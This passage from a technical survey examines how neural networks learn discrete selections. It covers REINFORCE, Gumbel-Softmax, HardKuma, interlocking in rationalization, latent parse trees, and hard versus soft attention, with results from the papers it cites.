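The average reward is a common but not always a good choice of baseline. *Collective is different* (2025), a paper on self-organised patterns, derives the constant baseline that minimises the variance. It is an average of the rewards, each weighted by the squared slope of the log-probability of the choice that earned it. In the example above, this gives 0.5. If A already has a probability of 0.9, the best baseline is 0.1, and every sample then equals the true slope of 0.09. With the average reward of 0.9 as the baseline, the samples would be 0.01 for A and 0.81 for B. They would vary more than the samples with no baseline, which would be 0.1 for A and 0 for B.

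A series of choices also makes it hard to determine which steps contributed to the reward. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per step. REINFORCE multiplies every term by the same final reward. If a sequence contains a wrong step but happens to end in the right answer, the wrong step becomes more likely along with the others. Further samples correct this only if the right step leads to a higher reward often enough for the difference to be detectable.

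### Right answers from wrong steps

To check whether a model has learned the right steps, researchers need to know what those steps are. *Coupling Distributed and Symbolic Execution for Natural Language Queries* (Mou, Lu and colleagues, 2017) uses artificial questions about tables. One example table gives the year, city, host country's area and duration of each Olympic Games. To find how long the Games lasted in the largest host country, one picks the row with the largest area and then reads its duration.

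They compared two networks. The soft one follows an earlier design by Yin and colleagues. At each step, it gives every column a weight, uses those weights to blend the cells of each row, and updates a vector of information about each row. At the end, it gives every cell in the table a probability of being the answer.

The discrete network picks one operation and one column at each step. It has six operations:

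- select the row whose value the question mentions
- select the row with the smallest value
- select the row with the largest value
- select the rows with a greater value than a row it selected earlier
- select the rows with a smaller value than a row it selected earlier
- read the value in the selected row

After each step, a list of ones and zeros records which rows remain selected. The network chooses all its steps from the question alone, so the result of one step doesn't affect the next choice.

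The hardest questions need four steps. One asks how long the latest Games lasted in a country smaller than the host with a GDP of 250. The network has to find the row with a GDP of 250, keep the rows with a smaller area, pick the latest year among them and read the duration.

With six operations and ten columns, the model has 60 options at each step. A random policy finds the correct four-step sequence with probability 1/(6⁴ × 10⁴), or about 7.7 in 100 million. Mou and colleagues put the chance of a right answer at 1%, because the table has 100 cells. That is about 130,000 times as high, so almost every reward an untrained model receives on such a question reinforces a sequence with at least one wrong step.

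Mou and colleagues trained on 25,000 questions, each with its own table, and tested on 10,000 others. The discrete network received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. During training, they gave it the number of steps each question needed, but not the steps themselves.

They also helped the network explore. It tried ten sequences for each question, and one time in ten it picked an action uniformly at random instead of following its policy. Without a rule like this, a policy that has settled on poor choices rarely tries anything else. JUMPER's small reward for waiting also kept its policy from settling too early. The baseline was the average reward over the attempts at the same question. GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced to train language models to reason, uses a similar baseline.

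Finally, they set negative adjusted rewards to zero, so that the network learned from successes and ignored failures. Bad attempts then disrupt training less, but some of the benefit of a baseline is lost. In the two-option example, a draw of B would again contribute nothing. If all ten attempts at a question fail, the network learns nothing from that question. At a success rate of 1%, this happens about 90% of the time.

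The results below show how often each network gave the right answer and how often every step was correct. "Pretrained" refers to a discrete network that first learned from the soft one. The soft network has no step scores because its blended steps don't correspond to definite operations.

| Type of question | Right answer, soft | Right answer, REINFORCE alone | Right answer, pretrained | All steps correct, REINFORCE alone | All steps correct, pretrained |
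|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 96.2% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Superlative | 98.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Superlative with a condition | 80.4% | 51.9% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
| Nested question | 60.5% | 52.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Overall | 84.0% | 75.8% | 99.8% | 49.5% | 97.6% |

On the two harder types, REINFORCE alone never found a fully correct sequence, yet more than half of its answers were right. Mou and colleagues found that the network had learned only the last one or two steps. In the Olympic example, it might get the steps about GDP and area wrong but still pick the latest year and read the duration. The answer is right if the latest Games it considers happen to meet the condition, which Mou and colleagues estimate is true about half the time.

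A policy like this is hard to improve. It already earns a reward on half its attempts, and there are 60 × 60 = 3,600 possible pairs for the first two steps. Getting only one of the two steps right may not raise the reward. Of three training runs with different starting parameters, one still produced almost no correct sequences after 2,000 passes through the data. The other two made no progress for about 200 passes, then improved, levelling off at around 50% correct sequences and 75% right answers. The table reports the best of the three.

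### Soft attention as a guide

Mou and colleagues noticed that the soft network usually gave its largest weight to the correct column, so they trained the discrete network to imitate those choices for 40 passes before using REINFORCE. After the imitation stage, up to 70% of the discrete network's column choices were correct.

This stage did not improve the choice of operations, so the discrete network's answers were still almost all wrong at the end of it. But it made the search far smaller. If each of four columns is right 70% of the time and the operations are random, the chance of a correct sequence is about 1 in 5,400, compared with 1 in 13 million before. Accuracy rose sharply after a few passes of REINFORCE and eventually reached 99.8%, with 97.6% of the sequences fully correct. The finished network was also two to five times as fast as the soft one.

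The pretrained network still took some wrong steps. On superlatives with a condition, 99.9% of its answers were right but only 91.0% of its step sequences were, so checking only the answers would have missed the wrong steps on about 9% of the questions.

Next, Mou and colleagues retrained the soft network to match the discrete network's column choices as well as to give the right answer. The soft network's accuracy rose from 84.0% to 96.5%, about the same as the 96.4% that Yin and colleagues had reached with the true steps as training data. In the example Mou and colleagues show, the soft network's attention was wrong and scattered at the first step before retraining, and almost perfect at every step afterward.

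So the soft network could follow the right steps, but training on answers alone had not taught it to. Soft attention can therefore fail in this way too, although the failure was more severe with discrete choices. Discrete steps made the failure easier to measure, since anyone can compare "largest value, area column" with the correct step.

The conditions were favourable because the questions came from templates and the six operations covered all of them. With real questions, researchers seldom have the correct steps to compare with the network's, and the network may need operations it was not given.

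### Differentiable stand-ins for a choice

Another way to avoid noisy samples is to replace the discrete choice with a relaxation, so that ordinary gradients can reach the selector. The most common relaxation in this field is Gumbel-Softmax, which takes the noisy draw described earlier and replaces its maximum with a softmax:

Sᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/λ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/λ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i, Gᵢ is its noise, and λ is a positive number called the temperature. Suppose two options have totals of 1.0 and 0.5 after the noise is added. At a temperature of 5, their weights are 0.52 and 0.48, a nearly even blend. At a temperature of 1, they are 0.62 and 0.38, and at 0.1 they are 0.993 and 0.007, which is almost a discrete choice.

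The gradient is correct for a model that receives these blends, but it is a biased estimate for the finished model, which will receive discrete choices. Huijben and colleagues explain that a lower temperature usually reduces the bias but increases the variance. Training often starts with a high temperature and gradually lowers it.

The method also requires that the rest of the model can process blends of the options and has a useful gradient. A predictor that reads word vectors meets both requirements. Mou and colleagues' discrete network doesn't, because it runs a program on the table and receives a reward of 1 or 0. REINFORCE can still train this network, since it needs only the reward.

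The straight-through method passes a discrete choice to the predictor, then computes the selector's gradient as if the choice had been a soft weight. The predictor never trains on blended inputs, but the gradient is for a different calculation from the one the model performed.

The simplest straight-through method can train a selector toward the wrong choice. Suppose a selector either keeps a word (z = 1) or drops it (z = 0), and the loss is (z − 0.45)². The loss is 0.2025 for dropping the word and 0.3025 for keeping it, so the selector should always drop it. If p is the probability of keeping the word, the expected loss rises at a rate of 0.1 as p increases, whatever p is. The straight-through method instead uses the slope of the loss at the sampled value of z, 2(z − 0.45), which is −0.9 for a dropped word and 1.1 for a kept one. When p is 0.1, the average slope is 0.9 × −0.9 + 0.1 × 1.1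 = −0.70, which has the wrong sign, so training makes the selector keep the word more often. It settles at p = 0.45, which would be the best weight for a soft model, although a discrete selector does best at p = 0.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, wanted to avoid both this bias and the noise of REINFORCE. Their HardKuma distribution produces exact zeros and ones, but also values in between. For each word, the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, that set the shape of the distribution. A draw then takes three steps:

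1. Draw a number u evenly between 0 and 1 and compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which also lies between 0 and 1.
2. Stretch the range slightly, for example to run from −0.1 to 1.1, with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
3. Set any negative t to 0 and any t above 1 to 1.

With a and b both at 0.5, a u of 0.1 gives a k of 0.036 and a t of −0.057, so the model drops the word. A u of 0.9 gives a t of 1.076, so the predictor receives the word's vector unchanged. A u of 0.5 gives a t of 0.575, so the predictor receives the vector multiplied by 0.575. With these settings, the multiplier is exactly 0 about 16% of the time, exactly 1 about 21% of the time, and a fraction otherwise.

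For a fixed u, the result changes smoothly with a and b except at the two cut-offs, which a draw hits with zero probability. The gradient is unbiased because the model runs with these partly continuous values during training. The probability of a zero also has an exact formula, so Bastings and colleagues could compute the expected number of kept words and steer it towards a chosen share of the text. When they tried the same steering on a REINFORCE-trained selector, training became unstable, and the selector sometimes kept every word.

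| Method | What the predictor receives in training | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Picked parts | None | High |
| Gumbel-Softmax | A blend | Yes, less at low temperatures | Lower, but rises as the temperature falls |
| Straight-through | Picked parts | Yes | Usually lower than REINFORCE |
| HardKuma | Parts multiplied by 0, 1 or a fraction | None for its own partly continuous model | Usually low |

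HardKuma still guarantees that dropped words don't reach the predictor. After training, the model gives each word a weight of zero, one or a fraction, whichever is most likely, so a highlighted word may have reached the predictor at only partial strength.

Bastings and colleagues compared HardKuma with their own REINFORCE-trained copy of the older selector, on the beer reviews that Lei and colleagues had used. When both kept the same share of words, HardKuma had higher precision for look (98.1% against 94.8%), smell (96.8% against 95.1%) and palate (89.8% against 80.5%). On a five-way film review task, HardKuma got 45.8% right with about 40% of the words, compared with 42.2% for the REINFORCE-trained selector and 47.4% for a model given the full text.

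Some of this gain may come from the fractional values and the control over length, which changed along with the gradient. Better training did not make the selector easier to understand. In Zheng and colleagues' synonym test, the HardKuma-type model changed its selections more often than the older type did.

### Selector and predictor can lock each other in

Even a perfect gradient may lead to a poor selection. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* explains why, using a two-sentence text whose first sentence is more informative. Suppose the selector starts by always picking the second sentence. The predictor learns to read that sentence and gets no practice with the first. If the selector then tries the first sentence, the predictor does badly, so the selector goes back to the second. The paper calls this interlocking and gives these illustrative losses.

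| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The lowest possible loss is 1, but a selector and predictor with a loss of 2 are stuck, because the loss rises to 10 if only the selector changes and to 20 if only the predictor changes.

Changing the selector gradually doesn't help either. Let π be the probability that the selector picks sentence 1. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss changes linearly as π goes from 0 to 1, from 20 to 1 for the first predictor and from 2 to 10 for the second. If the better of the two predictors is always used, the loss starts at 2, rises to 7.3 when π is two-thirds, and then falls to 1. Gradient descent starting at π = 0 would have to go uphill to reach the lower loss at π = 1. The paper proves that, in general, once the predictor has adapted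 as well as it can, the loss is concave in the selector's probabilities, so it is arched and can have low points at the corners. Sparse attention has the same weakness, because the predictor isn't trained on sentences with zero weight.

Soft attention avoids the arch under certain assumptions, because every sentence keeps some weight and the predictor learns from all of them. But the best soft weights may favour the less informative sentence.

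To test whether interlocking happens in practice, the researchers added a misleading clue to beer reviews. They put a comma or a full stop at the start of the first sentence, and the mark agreed with the label 70%, 75% or 80% of the time. The first sentence is usually about the beer's look, and it contained the right evidence for ratings of smell in only 0.5% of the test reviews. These are the results for smell with a selector like Lei and colleagues'. F1 measures the overlap between the selected words and those that annotators marked, on a scale of 0 to 100.

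| How often the mark matched the label | Accuracy | First sentence selected | F1 of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.7% | 12.6% | 63.4 |
| 75% | 84.4% | 25.3% | 52.3 |
| 80% | 83.3% | 99.9% | 3.4 |

The selections went from mostly right to almost entirely wrong, while accuracy fell by 1.4 points. A developer watching only accuracy would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The selections were still faithful, because the model was predicting from the first sentence and its punctuation mark.

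Signs of the same problem appeared without added clues. While learning to rate smell or palate, the selector chose the sentence about the beer overall in more than 20% of reviews during the first seven passes through the data.

The paper's remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that uses soft attention. The same weights serve as the soft attention weights and as the scores for the discrete selection. The selector learns from the soft predictor's loss, plus a penalty when the two predictors disagree. After training, A2R uses only the discrete predictor, so the guarantee about dropped text still applies. In Mou and colleagues' pretraining, soft attention likewise helps find the choices, and the discrete model makes the final prediction.

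With the 80% clue, A2R selected the first sentence in 29.8% of reviews, with an F1 of 53.2 and an accuracy of 85.8%. On ordinary reviews, F1 rose from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, but barely changed for look, where the researchers had seen no severe interlocking.

A2R failed in one test where the predictor trained only on first sentences for 20 passes before the selector started learning. For palate, A2R still picked the first sentence 97.0% of the time. A version guided only by soft attention did no better, so the cause may have been that the predictor relied too heavily on first sentences to produce useful gradients. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) adds that A2R isn't guaranteed to escape interlocking and has a setting that needs tuning.

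Researchers can also avoid joint gradient training, as FRESH does. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, argue that earlier remedies only reduce interlocking. They train the predictor separately and search for a selector using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. They report better results than several competing methods on one artificial and one real data set.

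### Parse trees that match no grammar

A table question has a known sequence of correct steps, but in many tasks, such as working out the structure of a sentence, the right steps are less clear. A parse tree groups words into phrases and those phrases into larger ones. In "I saw the man with the telescope", grouping "the man" with "with the telescope" means the man had the telescope, while grouping "saw the man" first means the speaker used it.

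Some networks build a tree over the words of a sentence through a series of discrete choices, then combine the word vectors in the order the tree sets. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, studied two that learn their trees only from the final task, which was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One learns its choices with REINFORCE and the other with straight-through Gumbel-Softmax.

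They compared the trees with those in the Penn Treebank, a collection of news sentences that linguists parsed by hand. They also trained each network five times and measured how well the trees from different runs agreed. Both measures are F1 scores from 0 to 100.

| Source of the trees | Accuracy on the task | Match with the Penn Treebank | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned with straight-through Gumbel-Softmax | 69.5% | 19.0 | 49.9 |
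| Comparable network trained to copy a parser | 68.1% | 54.3 | 73.2 |
| Learned with REINFORCE | 67.3% | 13.2 | 92.7 |
| Same network trained to copy a parser | 66.9% | 53.4 | 71.5 |
| Random trees | 68.0% | 21.3 | 32.6 |
| No trees, reads word by word | 69.1% | | |

Both kinds of learned tree gave slightly better accuracy than trees modelled on a real parser, though each accuracy figure comes from the best of five runs. Neither kind matched the Treebank better than random trees did.

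The REINFORCE network was self-consistent because it had learned a trivial rule. In almost every sentence, it merged the first two words, then added the third, the fourth, and so on to the end. It could do this by merging whenever possible, regardless of the words. A person who fully understands this rule still learns nothing from it about how the network interprets a sentence.

The Gumbel-Softmax network produced more varied trees. In 77.4% of sentences, it joined the first two words, which gave groups such as "Kings frequently". It often joined a negation to the next word, which makes sense for some phrases but not for "not at all", where it grouped "not at". It treated words such as "the" and "with" inconsistently and formed groups such as "discussed the".

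A network's trees can differ from the Treebank's without being wrong, since nothing requires a network to use the grammar that linguists use. But if the network had found a better grammar, different runs should have found roughly the same one. Williams and colleagues got similar accuracy from runs whose trees agreed only about half the time. Random trees also worked almost as well, so the part of the network that combines the words can evidently work with nearly any tree. The final answers therefore contain little information about which tree would be best.

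The trees are also less informative than they seem, because a recurrent layer in these versions of the networks had already mixed information between the words before the first merge.

### Learning from a stronger selector

Learning selection and prediction together is still difficult. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, call it a "chicken and egg" problem because the selector needs a good predictor to learn what matters, and the predictor needs good selections to learn the task. They found that the problem is worse for small networks.

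Their method, REKD, trains a larger selector and predictor first and uses them as a teacher for a smaller pair. The teacher provides a probability of keeping each word or image patch, as well as a probability for each label. The student's loss combines its own training with imitation:

Loss = α × (own loss) + (1 − α) × (difference from the teacher)

The first part of the student's training loss covers its prediction errors and the length of its selection, and the second measures how far its probabilities for selections and labels are from the teacher's. Both models use straight-through Gumbel-Softmax with a temperature that falls from 5 to 0.1, so the student imitates vague preferences over many parts of the input at first and nearly definite picks later.

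Dai and Goebel tested transformers on film reviews and two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with the second grouped into 20 classes. The selectors kept about 10% of the text or 15% of the image patches. The accuracies are averages over ten runs.

| Task and size of model | Full input | Selection, trained alone | Selection, with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, base | 98.4% | 96.4% | |
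| CIFAR-10, small | 98.1% | 88.9% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10, tiny | 96.8% | 79.7% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100, base | 94.7% | 83.0% | |
| CIFAR-100, small | 94.4% | 77.9% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100, tiny | 90.3% | 64.5% | 77.7% |
| Film reviews, base | 91.4% | 91.2% | |
| Film reviews, small | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| Film reviews, mini | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the three models are almost equally accurate with the full image, but restricting them to 15% of the patches lowers accuracy by 2.0 points for the largest model and 17.1 for the smallest. With a teacher, the smallest model recovers most of the lost accuracy. It could therefore select a good set of patches, at least when it could follow the teacher's choices, but it had not learned to do so from the labels alone.

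On film reviews, the students beat models of the same size that read the full text. The comparison favours the students, because they also learned from the teacher's label probabilities and the full-text models had no teacher.

Dai and Goebel judge selections by how accurately the model predicts from them, and reject agreement with human annotations as an objective test. In their example, a model predicts cancer from the hospital's name in a radiology report. Annotators would mark the name as a bad reason, but a selection that contains it reveals a fault in the model.

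Their argument against annotations is sound for faithfulness, but a selector can reach high accuracy by encoding the answer in its choice of parts, as L2X did. Dai and Goebel acknowledge that their design does not rule out such codes. They expect imitation to limit them, because a student that must copy the teacher's selections has less freedom to develop its own code, but if the teacher uses a code, the student could learn it. They therefore suggest validating the teacher's selections before training the student on them, but note that this is difficult on real data, where nobody knows for certain which features matter.

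## What discrete choice does to accuracy

A discrete model can be inaccurate because it discards something useful or because it didn't learn what to keep during training. The second problem affected Dai and Goebel's smallest image model before it was trained with a teacher. Telling these causes apart requires comparing models that do the same task and differ only in the kind of selection they use.

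The mosaic task is well suited to testing how discrete choice affects accuracy. One segment contains all the evidence, so a perfect selector loses nothing by discarding the rest. If a discrete model does worse than a soft one on this task, the cause is its training.

### Accuracy and focus on the mosaic task

Vashisht and Ramaswamy built mosaics of 5 or 20 segments from CIFAR10 and from CIFAR100, a similar collection with 100 categories. They trained models with the soft, hard and marginal-likelihood losses and gave each method the same computing time. They also tried a hybrid that starts with the soft loss and switches to the hard one.

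Accuracy doesn't show whether a model focused on the right segment. Vashisht and Ramaswamy therefore also measured the share of test cases in which the selector's weight on the true segment and the probability of the correct label were both above 0.8. They call this share the "strongly accurate interpretable fraction", and it appears in the table as "focused share". Each cell gives the focused share first and then the accuracy, both in per cent.

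| Task | Hard | Soft | Soft, then hard | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 5 segments | 37.8 / 63.3 | 37.1 / 75.3 | 59.0 / 76.6 | 62.0 / 77.9 |
| CIFAR10, 20 segments | 1.9 / 42.1 | 23.8 / 65.2 | 38.2 / 66.0 | 47.2 / 71.0 |
| CIFAR100, 5 segments | 13.6 / 46.6 | 79.2 / 83.2 | 83.2 / 80.0 | 77.5 / 79.7 |
| CIFAR100, 20 segments | 1.7 / 8.2 | 67.0 / 72.2 | 66.8 / 71.0 | 66.5 / 69.0 |

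The entry for the hybrid on CIFAR100 with 5 segments looks wrong. Its focused share is higher than its accuracy, but every focused case should also count as correct, because a label with a probability above 0.8 always has the highest probability. The results don't include the spread between runs, so gaps of a point or two may be noise.

Hard training alone gave the lowest accuracy on all four tasks. On CIFAR10 with 5 segments, it was 12 points behind soft attention. The hybrid closed that gap completely, even though it ends training with the same hard loss and picks a single segment when run in the usual way for that loss. On CIFAR100 with 20 segments, the hybrid's different starting point raised accuracy from 8.2% to 71.0%, within about a point of soft attention. Nearly all of the deficit on these mosaics therefore came from how training began. Some of it may also reflect the equal time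 limit, since hard training is slow at first and might have caught up later.

The two simple methods failed in different ways on CIFAR10. The soft models usually predicted the label with high confidence but often spread their weight over several segments. With 5 segments, only about half of their correct answers came with a confident focus on the true one. The hard models usually selected a segment with high confidence, whether or not it was the true one, and were less confident in the label. The task has three classes, so a guess from a background segment is right a third of the time. A model that labelled the true segment correctly whenever it picked it, and guessed otherwise, would reach 63.3% accuracy by picking the true segment only 45% of the time.

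Soft attention sometimes focused well. On CIFAR100 with 5 segments, its focused share was 79.2% and its accuracy was 83.2%, so a person who trusted its highest weight would usually have been right.

The order changed again on HateXplain, a set of posts that people labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal, marking the words that justified each label. The focus score here is the total weight on the marked words. Vashisht and Ramaswamy ran the test with plain word vectors and again with a self-attention layer that first mixes information between words.

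| Input to the selector | Hard | Soft | Soft, then hard | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain word vectors | 2.7 / 54.3 | 4.6 / 51.6 | 21.6 / 54.6 | 22.6 / 54.6 |
| Mixed word vectors | 23.4 / 49.8 | 9.2 / 49.6 | 24.6 / 49.0 | 19.2 / 44.7 |

With plain vectors, models trained with hard selection were more accurate than those trained with soft attention, but they rarely focused confidently on the words people had marked. With mixed vectors, the two were equally accurate and the hard-trained models focused better on the marked words. This better focus is weak evidence of which words the model used, because the vectors are mixed. In either setting, a low focus score could mean that the model found clues people hadn't marked.

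### Why the start of training matters

To explain the pattern, Vashisht and Ramaswamy fixed the weight on the true segment and trained only the predictor. They then calculated how much the loss would fall if that weight rose by 0.01, which measures how strongly training pushes the selector to improve.

The soft incentive fades as the weight grows, as in the earlier car example. The hard incentive stayed constant in that example, where the predictor was already good, but in these experiments it starts small and grows. If the selector gives each of five segments a weight of 0.2, 80% of the predictor's training signal comes from background photographs whose labels are unrelated to their content. The predictor learns slowly, and until it can recognise a car, choosing a better segment brings little benefit. Once the selector is fairly good, the incentive becomes strong and pushes the weight close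 to one. Selectors that never get that far stay near their starting point. The marginal-likelihood loss provides a useful incentive throughout.

A simplified version of the task shows the mechanism in numbers. Vashisht and Ramaswamy assumed a linear selector and predictor, and true segments that share no features with each other or with the background. For this case they derived exact equations for training. Suppose there are C classes, the true segment has weight a, and the predictor gives the correct class a lead of μ over the others in the logit when it receives the true segment alone. The incentives are then:

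Soft incentive = μ(C − 1) / (e^(aμ) + C − 1)

Hard incentive = log(C e^μ / (e^μ + C − 1))

With 20 classes, a weight of 0.05 and a weak predictor with a lead of 1, the soft and hard incentives are about equal, at 0.95 and 0.92. With a lead of 10, the soft incentive rises to 9.2, while the hard one levels off at 3.0. If the weight then grows to 0.9, the soft incentive falls to 0.02 and the hard one stays at 3.0.

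The predictor also gets stronger faster under the soft loss. By the paper's equations, at a weight of 0.05 and a lead of 5, the lead grows about eight times as fast as under the hard loss. A soft predictor receives the evidence at a twentieth of its full strength and has to amplify it, and the more it amplifies, the more an increase in weight helps. A hard predictor receives the evidence at full strength whenever the selector picks the right segment. At a lead of 5, it already gives the correct answer a probability of 89% in those cases, so it has little left to learn.

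In this simplified setting, all three losses eventually lead to the same ideal solution, apart from a scaling factor, and differ only in speed. This supports the view that the hard loss does not inherently reduce accuracy on tasks with a single relevant segment, though real networks can get stuck during training in ways that the linear one cannot.

### Variational attention

The marginal-likelihood loss did best on CIFAR10, but it requires a run of the predictor on every segment. Deng and colleagues, who treat soft and hard attention as two ways of estimating the same underlying model, proposed variational attention as a cheaper substitute. It adds a helper network that receives the correct answer during training and proposes segments in the light of it. If the helper gives segment j a probability of qⱼ, the loss is:

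Variational loss = −Σⱼ qⱼ log p(y | xⱼ) + Σⱼ qⱼ log(qⱼ / aⱼ)

The second term penalises the helper for departing from the selector's weights. If the two match exactly, that term is zero and only the hard loss remains.

In the earlier example of a mosaic with a weight of 0.4 on the car, the hard loss was 0.416 and the marginal-likelihood loss 0.357. A helper that receives the label "car" can raise the probability of the car segment from 0.4 to 0.57, because the label is more likely given that segment than given a frog. The variational loss then equals the marginal-likelihood loss of 0.357. Training can draw a segment from the helper's probabilities instead of running the predictor on every segment, and it draws the car more often than it would with the original weights. The model uses the helper only during training, because the helper needs the label as input.

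According to Vashisht and Ramaswamy, earlier research found that latent-variable attention models of this kind perform better than soft attention. If so, discrete methods can surpass soft attention.

### Captions and questions about images

Captioning tests soft and hard attention on real photographs, and the evidence appears to conflict. Xu and colleagues reported these scores in 2015 for their soft and hard captioners. BLEU-4 and METEOR both measure overlap with human-written captions.

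| Data set | BLEU-4, soft | BLEU-4, hard | METEOR, soft | METEOR, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k (8,000 images) | 19.5 | 21.3 | 18.93 | 20.30 |
| Flickr30k (30,000 images) | 19.1 | 19.9 | 18.49 | 18.46 |
| COCO (82,783 images) | 24.3 | 25.0 | 23.90 | 23.04 |

The hard version has a higher BLEU-4 score than the soft version on every dataset, but a lower METEOR score on the two larger ones. Eight years later, Vashisht and Ramaswamy trained the same type of captioner on COCO and got a BLEU-4 score of 20.9 with soft attention and 10.4 with hard attention.

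The likely explanation is that Xu and colleagues' hard model was partly soft. They replaced the sampled location with the weighted average of all locations for about half of the images in training, which made learning more stable. Vashisht and Ramaswamy point out that this made the model an accidental hybrid. Their deliberate hybrid scored 20.4, close to soft attention. They also measured how often the model's weight fell on an object while it produced the word for that object, with a lower threshold of 0.3 because an image has 196 locations. The focused share was 11.1% for hard attention, 23.2% for soft and 24.2% for the hybrid. The two studies differ in other training details, so their absolute scores aren't comparable.

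Xu and colleagues' comparison is also confounded in the other direction, because their soft model had two extras that the hard one lacked. A penalty encouraged it to attend equally to every part of the image over the whole caption, and a gate scaled its attention up or down for each word.

The hard captioner picks one location per word, but it also receives information from the rest of the image. Each of the 196 vectors summarises a region that overlaps heavily with its neighbours, and the network that writes the caption starts from an average of all 196. When the captioner picks the location of a dog, it has therefore already received a summary of the park around it. This probably helps to explain why picking one location per word reduced accuracy so little. It also means we can't be sure that only the picked regions influenced the caption.

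A related task is answering written questions about an image. In *Learning Visual Question Answering by Bootstrapping Hard Attention*, Malinowski, Doersch and colleagues (2018) report that their hard-attention model matched similar soft models and sometimes beat them, while ignoring some of the image features entirely. They avoided most of the training problem by selecting features by magnitude, which the network was already computing. This worked because features with large values were more often relevant.

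Discarding features also saves computation, especially in networks that compare every location with every other. If a model keeps a quarter of the locations, it has a sixteenth as many pairs to compare. The selection rule is simple to state, but it doesn't explain why the network gave one region larger values than another.

### ImageNet from six patches

The 2014 glimpse model worked on handwritten digits. *Saccader* (Elsayed, Kornblith and Le, 2019) applied the idea to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Its model chooses six of 361 overlapping patches, each 77 by 77 pixels, from an image of 224 by 224 pixels. It produces a set of logits for each chosen patch and averages them, so a person can calculate how much each patch added to the result. This isn't possible with the older glimpse model because it merges its glimpses into one state.

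REINFORCE alone was not enough to train it. At the start, a random choice of six patches rarely leads to the right label among 1,000, so there is almost no reward to learn from. Elsayed and colleagues divided training into three stages:

1. They trained the predictor on the average of all 361 patches, using only the image's label.
2. They trained the selector to list patches in order of how strongly the predictor responded to them.
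3. They trained both parts together with REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 if the label after six patches was correct.

Accuracy was clearly lower without the second stage. The third stage also improved accuracy. A rule that took the patches with the strongest responses chose six views of nearly the same feature, so extra patches helped little. The trained selector chose more varied patches and was more accurate even when the total area was the same. As in the mosaic experiments, the predictor had to learn from every part of the input before a discrete selector was introduced.

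Saccader's best version used higher-resolution images and passed its six patches to a second, larger network. It labeled 75.03% of images correctly, with the second network processing 29.47% of each image. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that the model still lags behind the best ordinary networks. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports 77.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50 on full images of 224 by 224 pixels. That network has only about a fifth as many parameters as Saccader's best version, so selecting patches probably lowers accuracy by more than the 2.6-point difference between them.

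Elsayed and colleagues checked that the patches mattered by blacking them out and giving the rest of the image to an ordinary network. Its accuracy fell further than when they blacked out patches chosen by other selection methods. This shows that the patches contain evidence a typical classifier needs. The test doesn't explain why Saccader picked them. Elsayed and colleagues say the selection remains hard to interpret because the selector has access to the whole image.

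### AdaptiveNN: a blurred view first

Wang and colleagues closed the remaining gap with a model called AdaptiveNN. It first processes a shrunken copy of the whole image, then chooses patches one at a time at full resolution and adds their features to its state. A separate value network estimates how much another patch would reduce the loss, and the model stops when the estimate falls below a threshold. The operator can trade accuracy for speed by changing the threshold, without retraining the model.

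They trained the choice of patches with PPO, a method related to REINFORCE but more stable, and used the value network's estimate as the baseline. Each patch is rewarded for the reductions in loss that follow it, and later reductions count for less. The selector therefore gets feedback on each step, whereas the glimpse model and Saccader received one reward at the end.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet when every image gets the same number of patches. Wang and colleagues built on two standard networks, DeiT-S and ResNet-50. The last row gives each network's best result on the full image without any selection.

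| Input | Built on DeiT-S | Built on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred view only | 74.2% | 72.9% |
| Blurred view and 1 patch | 79.6% | 77.4% |
| Blurred view and 2 patches | 81.0% | 78.8% |
| Blurred view and 4 patches | 82.2% | 79.8% |
| Ordinary network, full image | 81.6% | 79.1% |

Selection barely changed accuracy here and used much less computation. The ordinary DeiT-S needs 15.5 billion arithmetic operations per image to reach 81.6% accuracy, and AdaptiveNN matches it with 2.9 billion, 5.4 times fewer. But that DeiT-S runs on images of 384 by 384 pixels, while AdaptiveNN takes its patches from images of 288 by 288. At 288 by 288, DeiT-S reaches 80.9% with 8.0 billion operations and AdaptiveNN reaches 80.8% with 2.4 billion, 3.3 times fewer.

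AdaptiveNN uses one network for the blurred view, a second for the patches and a third to produce the label, so it has roughly twice as many layers as DeiT-S. Some of its accuracy may come from this extra capacity, although Wang and colleagues describe the selection mechanism as the only difference from the ordinary networks.

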